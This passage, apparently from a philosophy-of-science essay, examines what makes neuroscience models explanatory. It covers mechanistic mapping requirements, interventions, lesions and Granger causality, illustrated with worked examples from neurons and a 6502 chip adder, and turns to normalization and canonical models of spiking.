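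Craver's earlier paper contains a reply based on Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass. An experimenter can change the angle at which the light arrives and use the law to calculate the result, so the law answers some what-if questions. But it does not explain why light bends. Craver thinks the equations for n, m and h likewise show how conductance depends on voltage but not why.

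Both sides can be right, because they are explaining different things. If someone asks why the potassium current increased, "because the voltage rose" is a causal explanation, and the equations give the size of the increase. If someone asks how a rise in voltage lets more potassium through, the answer has to mention channels. Craver limits his account to explanations of the second kind, which show how the parts of a whole produce what it does. He goes too far when he writes that scientists could explain the action potential, and "not merely" model it, only once they had discovered the molecular mechanisms.

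### The model-to-mechanism mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the mechanists' judgements into a general requirement, *model-to-mechanism mapping*, or 3M. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes their wording. In a successful explanatory model in cognitive or systems neuroscience:

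- (a) the variables correspond to "components, activities, properties, and organizational features" of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and
- (b) the dependencies that the model posits among these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components, which may be quantifiable.

Read strictly, this requirement applies to every variable, so one fitted variable with no counterpart in the nerve would disqualify a model. David Kaplan's own version, in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (2011), is weaker. He holds that models explain "to the extent that" they describe the mechanism responsible, which makes explanation a matter of degree. He requires only that at least one variable correspond to a part of the mechanism and at least one dependency to a causal relation between parts. The Hodgkin-Huxley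 model easily meets this weaker requirement because of its sodium and potassium currents, even if n, m and h contribute nothing towards meeting it.

Kaplan adds that a model that meets the requirement explains better when it includes more of the relevant details of the mechanism. Ross and others reject this, and some deny that explanatory models need to map onto mechanisms at all.

### Receptive fields

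One of Kaplan and Craver's test cases comes from vision. A retinal ganglion cell, which sends signals from the eye towards the brain, responds to light in a small, roughly round area called its *receptive field*. In many of these cells, light in the centre of the area increases the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring reduces it. Robert Rodieck described this pattern in 1965 as the difference between two bell-shaped curves, or Gaussians:

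W(r) = (A₁ / πa₁²) e^(−r²/a₁²) − (A₂ / πa₂²) e^(−r²/a₂²)

W(r) is the effect of light at a distance r from the centre. A₁ and a₁ are the strength and width of a narrow curve, and A₂ and a₂ are those of a broader one. If the strengths are 1 and 0.8 and the widths are 1 and 3, light increases the response out to a distance of about 1.65 and reduces it beyond that. A disc of light that just fills this central area has a total effect of 0.73, while light over the whole field has an effect of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The formula therefore predicts that the cell will respond more than three times as strongly to the small disc as to light over the whole field.

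Einevoll and Plesser (2002), in *Linear mechanistic models for the dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus of cat*, call this formula descriptive. They studied a relay station between the eye and the cortex, and fitted the formula both to the signals one of its cells receives from the retina and to the signals the cell sends on. Both fits were good, but comparing the two sets of fitted numbers does not reveal which part of the circuit makes the output different from the input.

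To find out, they built a model in which a relay cell receives excitation from a ganglion cell, inhibition from interneurons, which are local cells driven by other ganglion cells, and feedback from the cortex. An earlier, simpler version implied a size for the interneurons' receptive fields and a spacing between neighbouring ganglion cells, and both agreed with published data. An advantage of a model that satisfies 3M is that researchers can check it against the real parts as well as against the output it was built to match.

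The simpler version still used Rodieck's formula for the signals from the retina, so a summary of one mechanism can serve as the input to an explanation of another. The formula can itself be read as a mechanism sketch if its broad curve stands for inhibition that spreads sideways through the retina. Cells that carry such inhibition exist, but the evidence for this interpretation comes from studies of those cells, not from how well the two curves fit the data.

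### Finger movements

The other test case concerns a switch in behaviour that people can try for themselves. They move both index fingers from side to side in time with each other. At low speeds they can do this as mirror images, with both fingers moving inwards together, or in parallel, with both moving left together. If they start in parallel and speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to the mirror pattern. If they start with the mirror pattern, speeding up causes no switch. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985:

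dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ is the difference in timing between the fingers, expressed as an angle. It is 0° for the mirror pattern and 180° for the parallel one. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. To see what follows, suppose that the fingers stray slightly from one of the patterns by an amount ε. Near 0°, ε changes at the rate −(a + 4b)ε, so it always shrinks and the fingers return to the mirror pattern. Near 180° the rate is (a − 4b)ε, so ε shrinks only while b is more than a quarter of a. With a set to 1:

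| b | Rate near the mirror pattern | Rate near the parallel pattern | Is the parallel pattern stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5ε | −3ε | Yes |
| 0.3 | −2.2ε | −0.2ε | Yes, but it recovers slowly |
| 0.2 | −1.8ε | +0.2ε | No |

The model accounts for the switch and for why it goes only one way. It also predicts that timing will become more variable just before the switch, when small errors die away slowly. Kelso and colleagues later observed this increase in variability.

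Some philosophers think a model explains the observed phenomena if it describes them accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Ross cites Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero, who argued for this view in 2008. Many philosophers understand such explanations as covering-law explanations, but Zednik (2011), in *Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, disputes that this account fits all such models.

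Kaplan and Craver object that variables of this sort "are not components in the sense of being the underlying parts" of a mechanism. The angle φ describes the movement that needs explaining, and a and b are not measurements of anything in the nervous system. A 1990 experiment by Richard Schmidt, Claudia Carello and Michael Turvey strengthens the objection. Two people who watched each other while swinging their legs showed the same kind of switch, although no nerves connect them, so the equation cannot be describing one particular circuit. It can be used to answer questions about speed, but not to predict how cutting the fibres between the two halves of the brain would affect the fingers. Other researchers, including Kelso, have since tried to derive the behaviour from activity in the cortex. Under 3M, success in this would be an advance in explanation.

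### Two models of an adder

A chip's adder provides a test of 3M for which engineers know the answer. One model of the adder is a table that lists the output for every input. The table has eight rows for a single column and 2¹⁷ = 131,072 rows for the eight columns of the 6502, which take two bytes and a carry. While the chip works normally, the table predicts every sum correctly. The other model is a diagram of the adder's gates and their connections.

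If the diagram correctly describes the chip, it satisfies both conditions of 3M. Each line corresponds to a wire, each symbol to a group of transistors, and the logical dependence of one digit on another to a causal relation between voltages. The table has variables only for the inputs and outputs, so it is a *phenomenal model*, one that reproduces what the adder does without describing the mechanism responsible.

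Taken literally, though, Kaplan's weaker version admits the table. The input and output wires are parts of the chip, and changing the voltage on an input wire changes the voltage on an output wire, so at least one variable and at least one dependency have counterparts in the chip. To exclude the table, we must add that the inputs and outputs belong to the phenomenon, and that the model must correspond to something between them. Kaplan and Craver surely intend this, since they want to separate explanations from mere descriptions, but requiring "at least one" variable and dependency does not guarantee it.

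The difference shows up when part of the circuit breaks. Suppose the wire that takes the carry from the ones column to the next column is stuck at 0. Someone with the diagram can work out that 3 + 1 will now give 2, because the ones column produces a 0 and its carry is lost, while someone with only the table would still get 4.

A gate diagram can also give the right outputs and still be wrong about how the chip works. An adder that calculates several carries at once has the same input-output table as one that passes them from column to column, so either diagram would fit every sum the chip produced. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) makes the general point that one can't tell a how-possibly model from a how-actually model just by looking at the model.

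Craver's advice to study a system under unusual conditions would help here. If an experimenter keeps increasing the clock speed, the adder will eventually not have time to finish. In a chip that passes the carry from column to column, 255 + 1 should fail at a lower speed than 170 + 85, because its carry has to go through all eight columns, while 170 + 85 (10101010 + 01010101 in binary) produces no carries. In a chip that works out the carries together, the two sums should fail at much closer speeds. Nobody needs this test for the 6502, because the netlist shows the path that the carry takes.

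## What do interventions show about the role of a part?

An experimenter who raises a chip's clock speed to see which sum fails first is changing one thing to learn what depends on it. James Woodward based an account of explanation on this idea. According to Woodward (1997), an explanation should both show that an outcome was to be expected and let people work out how it would have differed if the starting conditions had been different.

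The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength at a distance r from the wire is λ / (2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length and ε₀ is a physical constant. Physicists can derive this formula from Coulomb's law, and can use the same law to calculate how bending the wire into a loop or flattening it into a sheet would change the field. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

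This criterion excludes irrelevant facts that the covering-law account allows. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so we can deduce from this true generalisation that a particular man who takes them will not. But he would not become pregnant without them either, so the pills do not explain why he does not become pregnant.

### What counts as an intervention

On the account that Woodward published in 2003, C causes E if and only if some possible *intervention* on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values. An intervention on C is a change to C that can affect E only through C. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, quote the full definition, which has four conditions. Suppose that an experimenter wants to know whether wire X on a chip affects wire Y, and uses a probe to hold X at a high voltage. This is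 an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

- the probe causes X's voltage;
- nothing else affects X's voltage while the probe is on;
- the probe affects Y only through X, if it affects Y at all; and
- the use of the probe does not coincide with anything else that affects Y.

A probe would not qualify as an intervention on X if it drew enough current to lower the voltage across the whole chip, because it could then affect Y without going through X. It also would not qualify if the experimenter used it only when the clock was high, because the clock might have changed Y instead.

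### Shallow and deep explanations

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that explanations come in degrees. They consider a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers and U stands for unknown influences. If extra water changes the plant's height by about as much as the formula predicts, the formula explains the height to some extent, even though it isn't a law of nature. The formula fails if the gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably still hold, so it would give a deeper explanation.

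To explain anything, a formula must hold under some interventions, and it explains better if it holds under more. One way to improve an explanation is to turn background conditions into variables. By Galileo's law, the height of a drop in metres is 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds, so an object takes about 2 seconds to fall 20 metres. On Mars it would take about 3.3 seconds. We can calculate this from Newton's laws, because they include the planet's mass and radius, but not from Galileo's law.

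Hitchcock and Woodward require an explanatory formula to hold for values close to the actual ones, not just at a few scattered points. They compare a formula that is right only at scattered points to a broken watch that tells the right time twice a day. For example, the formula h + (h − 5)(h − 20) = 4.9t² agrees with Galileo's law for drops of 5 and 20 metres, because the added term is then zero. For a drop of 10 metres it gives 4.9t² = −40, which is impossible.

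By these standards, even a table of an adder's inputs and outputs explains a little, since it shows what the sum would be if the inputs were different. The gate diagram explains more, since one can also use it to work out what the sum would be if a wire were broken, but the two differ only in degree. The 3M requirement distinguishes them more sharply.

### Why prediction from past activity is weaker

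Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969, is a way to look for causes in recordings without intervening. The test compares a prediction of signal Y from its own past with one that also uses signal X's past. If researchers have recorded other signals, they add the pasts of those signals to both predictions.

Suppose that wire C is high or low at random at each step, as if somebody were tossing a coin. Its signal reaches X after one step and Y after two, by separate paths:

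X(t) = C(t − 1)

Y(t) = C(t − 2)

It follows that Y(t) = X(t − 1). If C is 1 at step 1 and 0 at step 2, the next steps might look like this:

| Step | C | X | Y | Y if the experimenter holds X at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Predictions of Y from its own past are right half the time, and predictions that also use the value of X one step earlier are always right. This is the strongest result Granger's test could give. But holding X at 1 doesn't change Y, because no path runs from X to Y. X can therefore be used to predict when Y is about to go high, but not to control Y.

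If the researchers also record C, the test would wrongly find that neither X nor C causes Y, because each adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the other. If X were a slightly unreliable copy of C, then C would predict Y better than X does, and the test would correctly pick out C. But this works only if the researchers have recorded C, and brain recordings usually miss most of the cells. Forcing X gives the right answer about X even if nobody knows that C exists.

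On the 6502, the clock and the current instruction reach many circuits at different moments. Such shared inputs may have caused the false link that Granger causality analysis produced between two parts of the decoder.

### Why a lesion is weaker than it looks

A lesion is an intervention, so a common source cannot mislead the experimenter in this way. If disabling a part changes the outcome, and the damage did not spread, the part had some influence under those conditions. But lesions can make an important part look idle, or make a part look important to a task when it has little to do with that task in particular.

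Suppose two gates compute the same digit, and another circuit outputs 1 if either gate does. Disabling a gate fixes its output at 0. When the digit should be 1, the circuit still outputs 1 unless both gates are disabled. An experimenter who disables one gate at a time will conclude that neither does anything. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, point out that kidneys are redundant in the same way. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no visible effect unless the body is under strain.

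Disabling parts in pairs would expose the two gates, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 1,565 transistors that none of the three games needed form about 1.2 million pairs. The result also depends on the kind of damage. If a damaged gate always gave 1 instead of 0, a single lesion would spoil the output, because the other gate could not cancel the error.

It is easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a part is specifically for adding because the chip can't add without it. Cutting the power line or the clock signal stops the chip from adding, but it also stops everything else the chip does.

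### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

It helps to separate three claims about a part:

- Its activity is *necessary* for a phenomenon, under given conditions, if the phenomenon fails without it.
- Its activity is *sufficient* if switching the part on produces the phenomenon without the usual input.
- Its activity is *specific* to a phenomenon if changing the part affects that phenomenon and not others.

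Experimenters lesion a part to test whether it is necessary for a phenomenon, and stimulate it to test whether its activity is sufficient. As an example of stimulation, The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* mentions experiments in which researchers use light to activate neurons in a rodent's central amygdala, and the animal freezes as if afraid. To test whether a part's role is specific to one phenomenon, experimenters have to compare several, and the answer depends on which ones they choose.

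Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" confuses necessity with specificity. Suppose one program adds 3 and 1, another adds 2 and 1, and both use the same adder. An experimenter tries two lesions. The first holds the carry wire from the ones column to the twos column at 0. The second holds the ones column's "A xor B" wire at 0, which is normally 1 when the two digits differ.

| | 3 + 1 | 2 + 1 |
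|---|---|---|
| No lesion | 4 | 3 |
| Carry wire fixed at 0 | 2 | 3 |
| "A xor B" wire fixed at 0 | 4 | 2 |

Each lesion breaks exactly one program, a pattern neuropsychologists call a *double dissociation*. They often take it as evidence that two tasks depend on different parts of the brain, but here both programs use both wires. In 2 + 1, the ones column produces no carry, so the carry wire is already at 0 and fixing it there changes nothing. In 3 + 1, the two digits in the ones column are the same, so the other wire is already at 0.

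The lesions therefore show only that certain faults cause failures with certain numbers. Calling the carry wire "the 3 + 1 wire" wrongly implies that only that sum needs it. The second program would also fail without the wire if it added 5 and 1.

For some transistors, Jonas and Kording found that one kind of damage during the start of the game stops Donkey Kong but not two other games. To be *for* Donkey Kong, a transistor would have to contribute something that other programs do not use, and none of these transistors does. "It passes on the carry" describes a part's role better than "it runs Donkey Kong", because one can use it to predict which other programs will fail without the part.

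### What neuroscientists call a mechanism

Neuroscientists use the word "mechanism" in ways that can hide these differences. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, describe a narrow use, for detailed accounts of small physical parts such as ion channels, and a broad use that covers almost any causal relationship. They distinguish between knowing that brain area A causes outcome B and knowing how it does so. A lesion can establish that A matters to B, and in the broad sense this is already a finding about mechanisms. The ambiguity matters in practice because journals and funders ask for mechanisms. The US National Institute of Mental Health, for example, accepts only "mechanistic" clinical trials under some of its grant schemes.

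The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and his student Henry Potter complain instead that neuroscientists pay too much attention to the activity that triggers behaviour. Mitchell argues in The Transmitter that the effect of a spike also depends on the connections and threshold of the cell that receives it. The neuroscientist Peter Tse calls these conditions *criterial causes*. Similarly, the effect of a high voltage on a shared wire in the chip depends on which register the decoder has connected to the wire. On Woodward's account, the connection is as much a cause as the voltage, because changing either one changes the result.

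The philosopher Aliya Rumana thinks it is misleading to treat the two alike. In her view, a system's structure explains what it can do, and its activity explains what it does on a particular occasion. She also thinks that finding the triggers is a useful first step. When people stop a movement they have already begun, brain scans show activity in part of the right frontal lobe. The location alone did not explain how people stop, but it drew researchers' attention to that area's connections. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the signal to stop takes a shorter path than the signal to move, so it can catch up.

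### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

A part has *constitutive relevance* to what a whole does if the part's activity helps make up what the whole does. In 2007 Craver proposed a test for this, called *mutual manipulability*. To establish relevance, it is enough to show that some change to the part's activity changes what the whole does, and that some change to what the whole does changes the part's activity.

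Craver and colleagues illustrate the test with the worm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. A researcher can disable a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still backs away, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm backs away without being touched. She can also test the link in the other direction by tapping the worm's head and recording whether the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

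The test rules out some things that recordings or lesions alone would not. When people perform a mental task, blood flow increases in parts of the brain. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes a passage in which Craver says that this increase is not part of the mechanism, because people can still perform the task if an experimenter prevents it. Nobody can complete a word from its first letters unless their heart is beating, but Craver treated the heartbeat as a background condition. Similarly, stopping the chip's clock stops the adding, but the clock ticks in the same way whether or not the chip is adding.

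### Can one change a whole without changing its parts?

Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the half of the test that starts from the whole is impossible to carry out. An intervention on the whole would have to affect the part only through the whole. But what a whole does cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes too, and the intervention could change that part through the whole only if the whole caused the change. Most mechanists deny that wholes and their parts cause each other, because the two overlap.

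Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when somebody touches it. Certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. This collapse is part of the folding, so the touch brings about both together. The touch therefore breaks the third of Woodward's conditions and is not an intervention on the folding that then affects the cells. If passing Craver's test is necessary for being a component, then no plant, chip or brain has any components.

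Craver and colleagues reply that they meant the test only as a sufficient condition for being a component, so a part that fails it may still be one. The original wording still fails, because a test that no part can pass can't identify any components. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Craver's use of the test to exclude blood flow.

Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this difficulty as evidence of constitution. An intervention is *fat-handed* if it changes more than its target. If the parts and the whole pass an amended version of Craver's test, and every intervention on the whole is fat-handed because it also changes some of those parts, the best explanation may be that the parts make up the whole. Şerban and Holm's *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments* describes a later version, the *No De-Coupling* account, on which constitution best explains why nobody can separate changes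 in the whole from changes in its components.

### The revised test

Craver and colleagues (2021) keep the experiments but describe them differently. They treat a phenomenon as a process that runs from an input to an output. Somebody who taps a worm's head intervenes on the input, not on the whole, which Woodward's conditions allow. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output, an idea that Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had put forward. Three experiments together can show this:

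| Experiment | Worm | Carry wire between the ones and twos columns |
|---|---|---|
| Give the input and block the part | The worm no longer backs away | 3 + 1 gives 2 |
| Activate the part directly | The worm backs away without a tap | 2 + 0 gives 4 |
| Give the input and record the part | The neuron fires and the worm backs away | The wire goes high and 3 + 1 gives 4 |

Craver and colleagues add that the part's activity has to match across the experiments. Brushing a worm's head with a hair makes the neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill it. But brushing never makes ALML fire fast enough to kill it. Without the matching requirement, one could wrongly conclude that ALML's firing connects a gentle touch to the neuron's death.

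Some components, such as kidneys and other redundant parts, can fail the blocking experiment. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails differently. The bicycle won't go without it, but nobody can drive the bicycle by activating the bracket, and pedalling does not change it. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component, so it is hard to see why the power line should not be a component of adding. Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket cannot lie causally between pedalling and moving if pedalling has no effect on it. They compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire, which the fire needs but the match does not produce.

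Baumgartner and Casini also argue that the revised account abandons two of Craver's original aims, because it treats constitutive relevance as a kind of causal relation and gives no way to show that something is *not* a component. The second problem matters more to experimenters, who need to tell the carry wire from the clock.

Finally, they describe a system in which a part passes all three experiments without ever carrying a signal from input to output. The system has a second route that bypasses the part, and it works differently under three background conditions:

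| Condition | What controls the part | What controls the output | Experiment that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always on, whatever the input | On only if the part and the second route are both on | Blocking |
| 2 | Off unless the experimenter activates it | The part | Activating |
| 3 | The input | The second route | Recording |

The input controls the part only under condition 3, when the part has no effect on the output. The example is artificial, but the same problem could arise on a real chip, where Wang and Kording found that disturbing the same transistor had large effects at one moment and small ones at others. Baumgartner and Casini propose keeping the background condition fixed, blocking the second route, and checking whether changing the input still changes the output. In their example it never does, which shows that the part does not link the input to the output. This check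 requires knowing that the second route exists, which is easy to establish with a netlist and much harder in a brain.

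## Can a model explain while leaving out the parts?

Neuroscientists use some models that leave out most of a circuit's parts, and they apply the same equation to circuits that work by different physical means. Under Kaplan and Craver's 3M requirement, such a model explains only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of a mechanism and what those parts do. Several philosophers think it can explain in other ways.

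### One equation for many circuits

Suppose a cell in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, prefers vertical stripes. Horizontal stripes alone do not make it fire, but if an experimenter lays them over the vertical ones as a *mask*, the cell responds less than it did to the vertical stripes alone. David Heeger proposed in 1992 that the signal driving the cell is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours, which prefer various angles. Neuroscientists call this *normalization*. In a simple form:

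response = c² / (σ² + c² + m²)

Here c is the contrast of the vertical stripes, m is the contrast of the mask, and σ is the contrast at which the cell reaches half its maximum response without a mask. If c and σ are both 10, the response without a mask is 100/200, or 0.50. A mask with a contrast of 20 adds 400 to the denominator, so the response drops to 100/600, or 0.17.

| Contrast of the vertical stripes | Response without a mask | Response with a mask of 20 |
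|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The equation accounts for several facts. The mask alone produces no response, because m appears only in the denominator. The response levels off as contrast rises. The cell also remains equally selective for angle at every contrast. If slanted stripes drive it half as well as vertical ones, the numerator becomes (c/2)² while the denominator stays the same, so the response is always a quarter as strong.

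Real cells do not become less selective for orientation as contrast rises. An older model by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel gets this wrong. In their model, the cell adds up signals from a row of spots and fires when the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 8, vertical stripes of contrast 10 would make the cell fire, but slanted ones would not, because they give it a drive of only 5. At contrast 40, the slanted stripes would give a drive of 20, and the cell would respond to both.

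In 2012 Heeger and Matteo Carandini called normalization a *canonical neural computation*, a standard operation that many circuits perform. It also fits data on hearing and on the fly's sense of smell, which involve different circuits. Even for the visual cortex, they kept describing the computation as a division while changing their minds about its physical basis. In 1994 they proposed that a cell's neighbours make its membrane leakier. In 2002, with Walter Senn, they proposed that the synapses bringing signals into the cortex weaken with use.

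### Explaining a computation by what it achieves

Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that models like this one explain, but not by describing a mechanism. If circuits can carry out the division in many ways, the details of any one circuit do little to explain why so many of them divide. Her explanation is that dividing lets neurons carry information efficiently. Dayan and Abbott's textbook calls this kind of model interpretive. Chirimuuta observes that Kaplan quotes the same textbook to distinguish descriptive from mechanistic models but never mentions interpretive ones.

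Division helps because the signals of neighbouring cells tend to overlap. A strong edge in a scene, for example, excites many of them at once. Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001) tested whether this could account for the responses of real neurons. They passed natural images and sounds through a bank of filters, then divided each filter's response by a weighted sum of its neighbours' responses. They chose the weights to suit the statistics of the images and sounds. The results matched typical neurons in the primary visual cortex and the auditory nerve well, and they concluded that the neurons' behaviour is "not an accident of biological implementation". This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to recordings, because they did not fit the weights to the neurons' responses.

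An explanation of this kind can answer what-if questions. Bucher and Brandenburger (2022), in *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments*, proved that when there is little noise, division is efficient only if the stimuli follow a particular distribution, in which most values are small but very large ones are more common than under a bell curve. If an animal's surroundings had different statistics, another code would be more efficient. Shawn Olsen and colleagues asked a similar question about the fly by varying the division in a computer simulation, and found that division made the neurons' signals less alike and boosted some weak ones. Their simulation represented each neuron by a single number, so it contained nothing about membranes or synapses.

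Chirimuuta's other main example is the *Gabor model* of receptive fields in the visual cortex. For a cell that prefers vertical stripes, the effect of light at a point (x, y) is:

w(x, y) = e^(−(x² + y²)/2s²) × cos(2πfx)

The first factor is a bell curve of width s, which confines the cell's response to a small patch of the visual field. The second is a wave with f cycles per degree, so light excites the cell in some vertical strips and inhibits it in the strips between them. The formula resembles the difference of two bell curves that Rodieck fitted to retinal cells, and mechanists treat both formulas as summaries.

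The Gabor model comes with a mathematical limit on information that one can work out without knowing how the cell is wired. A small patch fixes where a pattern is, but contains too few stripes to fix their spacing precisely. The product of the two uncertainties, measured as standard deviations, cannot be less than 1/(4π), or about 0.08. Dennis Gabor derived this limit for sound and radio signals in 1946, and John Daugman extended it to images in 1985. A pair of Gabor patterns with their waves a quarter of a cycle apart reaches this limit. If the pair locates a pattern to within 0.1 degrees, it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.8 cycles per degree in the spacing. If the patch were half as wide, the uncertainty about spacing would double.

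This result alone does not explain why the cells have Gabor-shaped receptive fields. The width of the patch determines how precise the cell can be, much as the height of a flagpole determines the length of its shadow. Explaining the shape by the precision reverses that dependence. A shadow's length would explain a pole's height if somebody had built the pole to cast a shadow of that length. Similarly, the cell's precision would explain the shape of its receptive field only if evolution or learning had favoured receptive fields that carry information well. An efficiency explanation therefore depends on a causal claim about how the circuit came to be the way it is, not about how its parts work now.

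Normalization also may not leave out the parts as clearly as Chirimuuta suggests. In Heeger's original account, the denominator stands for the activity of neighbouring cells in the cortex. This is a claim about a mechanism, and it easily meets Kaplan's weaker version of 3M, though it may be false. In 2002 Tobe Freeman and colleagues showed cats masks that drifted too fast to make cells in the visual cortex respond much, and these masks still suppressed the response to other stripes. Anyone who had used the equation as a sketch of cortical inhibition therefore had to look for a different mechanism, but the result didn't undermine using the equation to explain why division is useful.

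### Why different neurons behave alike

In 1948 Alan Hodgkin passed steady currents into single nerve fibres of crabs and sorted the fibres by how they responded. *Class I* neurons begin firing at a very low rate, which rises smoothly as the current increases. *Class II* neurons start abruptly at a higher rate, which changes little as the current increases. Researchers have since found class I neurons in the rat hippocampus, in the nerves that move crustaceans' muscles, and in most of the mammalian cortex. These cells are physically very different from one another. There are more than 100 kinds of potassium channel alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen kinds of ion channel.

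Ross asks why such different cells share this behaviour. Her answer is a mathematical argument that reduces detailed models of all these cells to a single equation. A list of the channels in one cell can't explain the shared behaviour, because other cells have different channels.

A modeler can simplify a model of a particular neuron, such as a set of equations like Hodgkin and Huxley's, by replacing variables that change much faster than the others with the values they are about to reach. This leaves two variables, the cell's voltage and a slower one for recovery after a spike. Richard FitzHugh began simplifying the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in a similar way around 1960, so that the whole system could be "easily visualized".

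With two variables, one can draw every state of the neuron as a point on a sheet of paper, and a spike as a trip round a loop. A resting neuron stays at one point. In every class I model, this resting point lies on the loop at the moment when the current becomes strong enough to abolish it, and the neuron then starts going round. Mathematicians call this kind of change a *saddle-node on invariant circle bifurcation*. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell proved that all models that change in this way can be transformed into the same *canonical model*:

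θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) r

The angle θ is the neuron's position on the loop, θ′ is how fast it moves, and r is the input relative to the threshold. The neuron comes to rest if r is below zero, but if r is above zero it keeps going round, spiking once per lap.

The equation shows why class I neurons start slowly. At θ = 0, where the resting point used to be, the speed is 2r, while on the far side of the loop it is always 2. With r = 0.01, the neuron crawls past θ = 0 at a hundredth of its speed on the far side. A whole lap takes π/√r units of time:

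| Input r | Time per spike | Spikes per 100 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| 0.04 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.01 | 31.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 314 | 0.3 |

As the input approaches the threshold, the laps grow longer without limit, so the firing rate starts from zero. After rescaling the input and the units of time for each cell, the pattern is the same for all of them.

The canonical model does not meet 3M. In it, r stands for an input from outside the cell and θ for the state of the whole cell, so neither corresponds to a component. Craver would call the model phenomenal. Ross partly agrees, accepting that one could see the equation by itself as merely a description. She thinks the explanation lies in the reduction, which shows that the differences between the cells can be removed without losing the behaviour.

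This idea comes from the philosopher Robert Batterman, who separates two kinds of "why" question. An explanation of why a particular rat neuron fires as it does will mention its ion channels, but an explanation of why neurons with different channels all fire in the same way must give a reason for ignoring the channels. Batterman's own examples come from physics. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks in much the same way for very different substances, roughly as the cube root of the number of degrees remaining. Physicists explain this by repeatedly averaging over small regions of the fluid, which removes the features specific to each kind of molecule until all these substances have the same description.

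Kaplan and Craver dismissed shared patterns as "merely suggestive". In their view, pointing out that other systems behave in the same way only adds to what needs explaining. Ross replies that the shared behaviour is what these neuroscientists want to explain. She is right about this, and her case refutes the claim that every explanation in neuroscience has to describe a mechanism.

But her explanation covers less than it may seem to. Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem shows that all neurons with this bifurcation must behave alike near the threshold, but not why so many neurons have it. That depends partly on details of the channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the squid describe a neuron that starts firing abruptly, and Connor and Stevens obtained a gradual start by adding a second potassium current. Researchers need the detailed models to find out which changes to a cell would move it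 from one class to another.

### What any adder has to do

Engineers explain many features of a chip without mentioning what its gates are made of. For example, one wire is enough to take the carry from each column of an adder to the next, because the carry is never more than 1. Two binary digits and a carry add up to at most 3, which is 11 in binary. If a chip added three numbers at once, the carry could be as high as 2 and would need two wires.

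Arithmetic also limits how fast an adder can be. The last carry in an eight-column adder can depend on all 17 inputs, which are the 16 bits of the two bytes and the incoming carry. If every gate has two inputs, a signal can depend on at most two of these inputs after one gate, four after two gates, and 16 after four gates. So some signals have to pass through at least five gates. This minimum is the same whether the gates are made from transistors, relays or water valves.

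Philosophers used to conclude from explanations of this kind that psychologists could leave the brain's hardware to neuroscientists. One computer can run many programs on the same hardware, and each program explains a different ability. If the brain is such a computer, psychologists can explain thinking by working out its programs. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) quotes Hilary Putnam's remark that "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter". The philosopher Robert Cummins thought that an analysis of what a system does puts only "very indirect constraints" on an account of its components.

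Boone and Piccinini think this takes an analogy with current technology too far, as people once did when they compared the soul to pumps and fountains. They hold that brains have many levels of mechanism, from molecules to whole systems, and that findings at each level limit what can be true at the others. They reject the idea that thinking belongs to one level and everything below it is just hardware. A year later they argued that even an ideally complete account of a mechanism leaves things out, because we have to ignore some details to identify the components and causal powers that a general phenomenon depends on.

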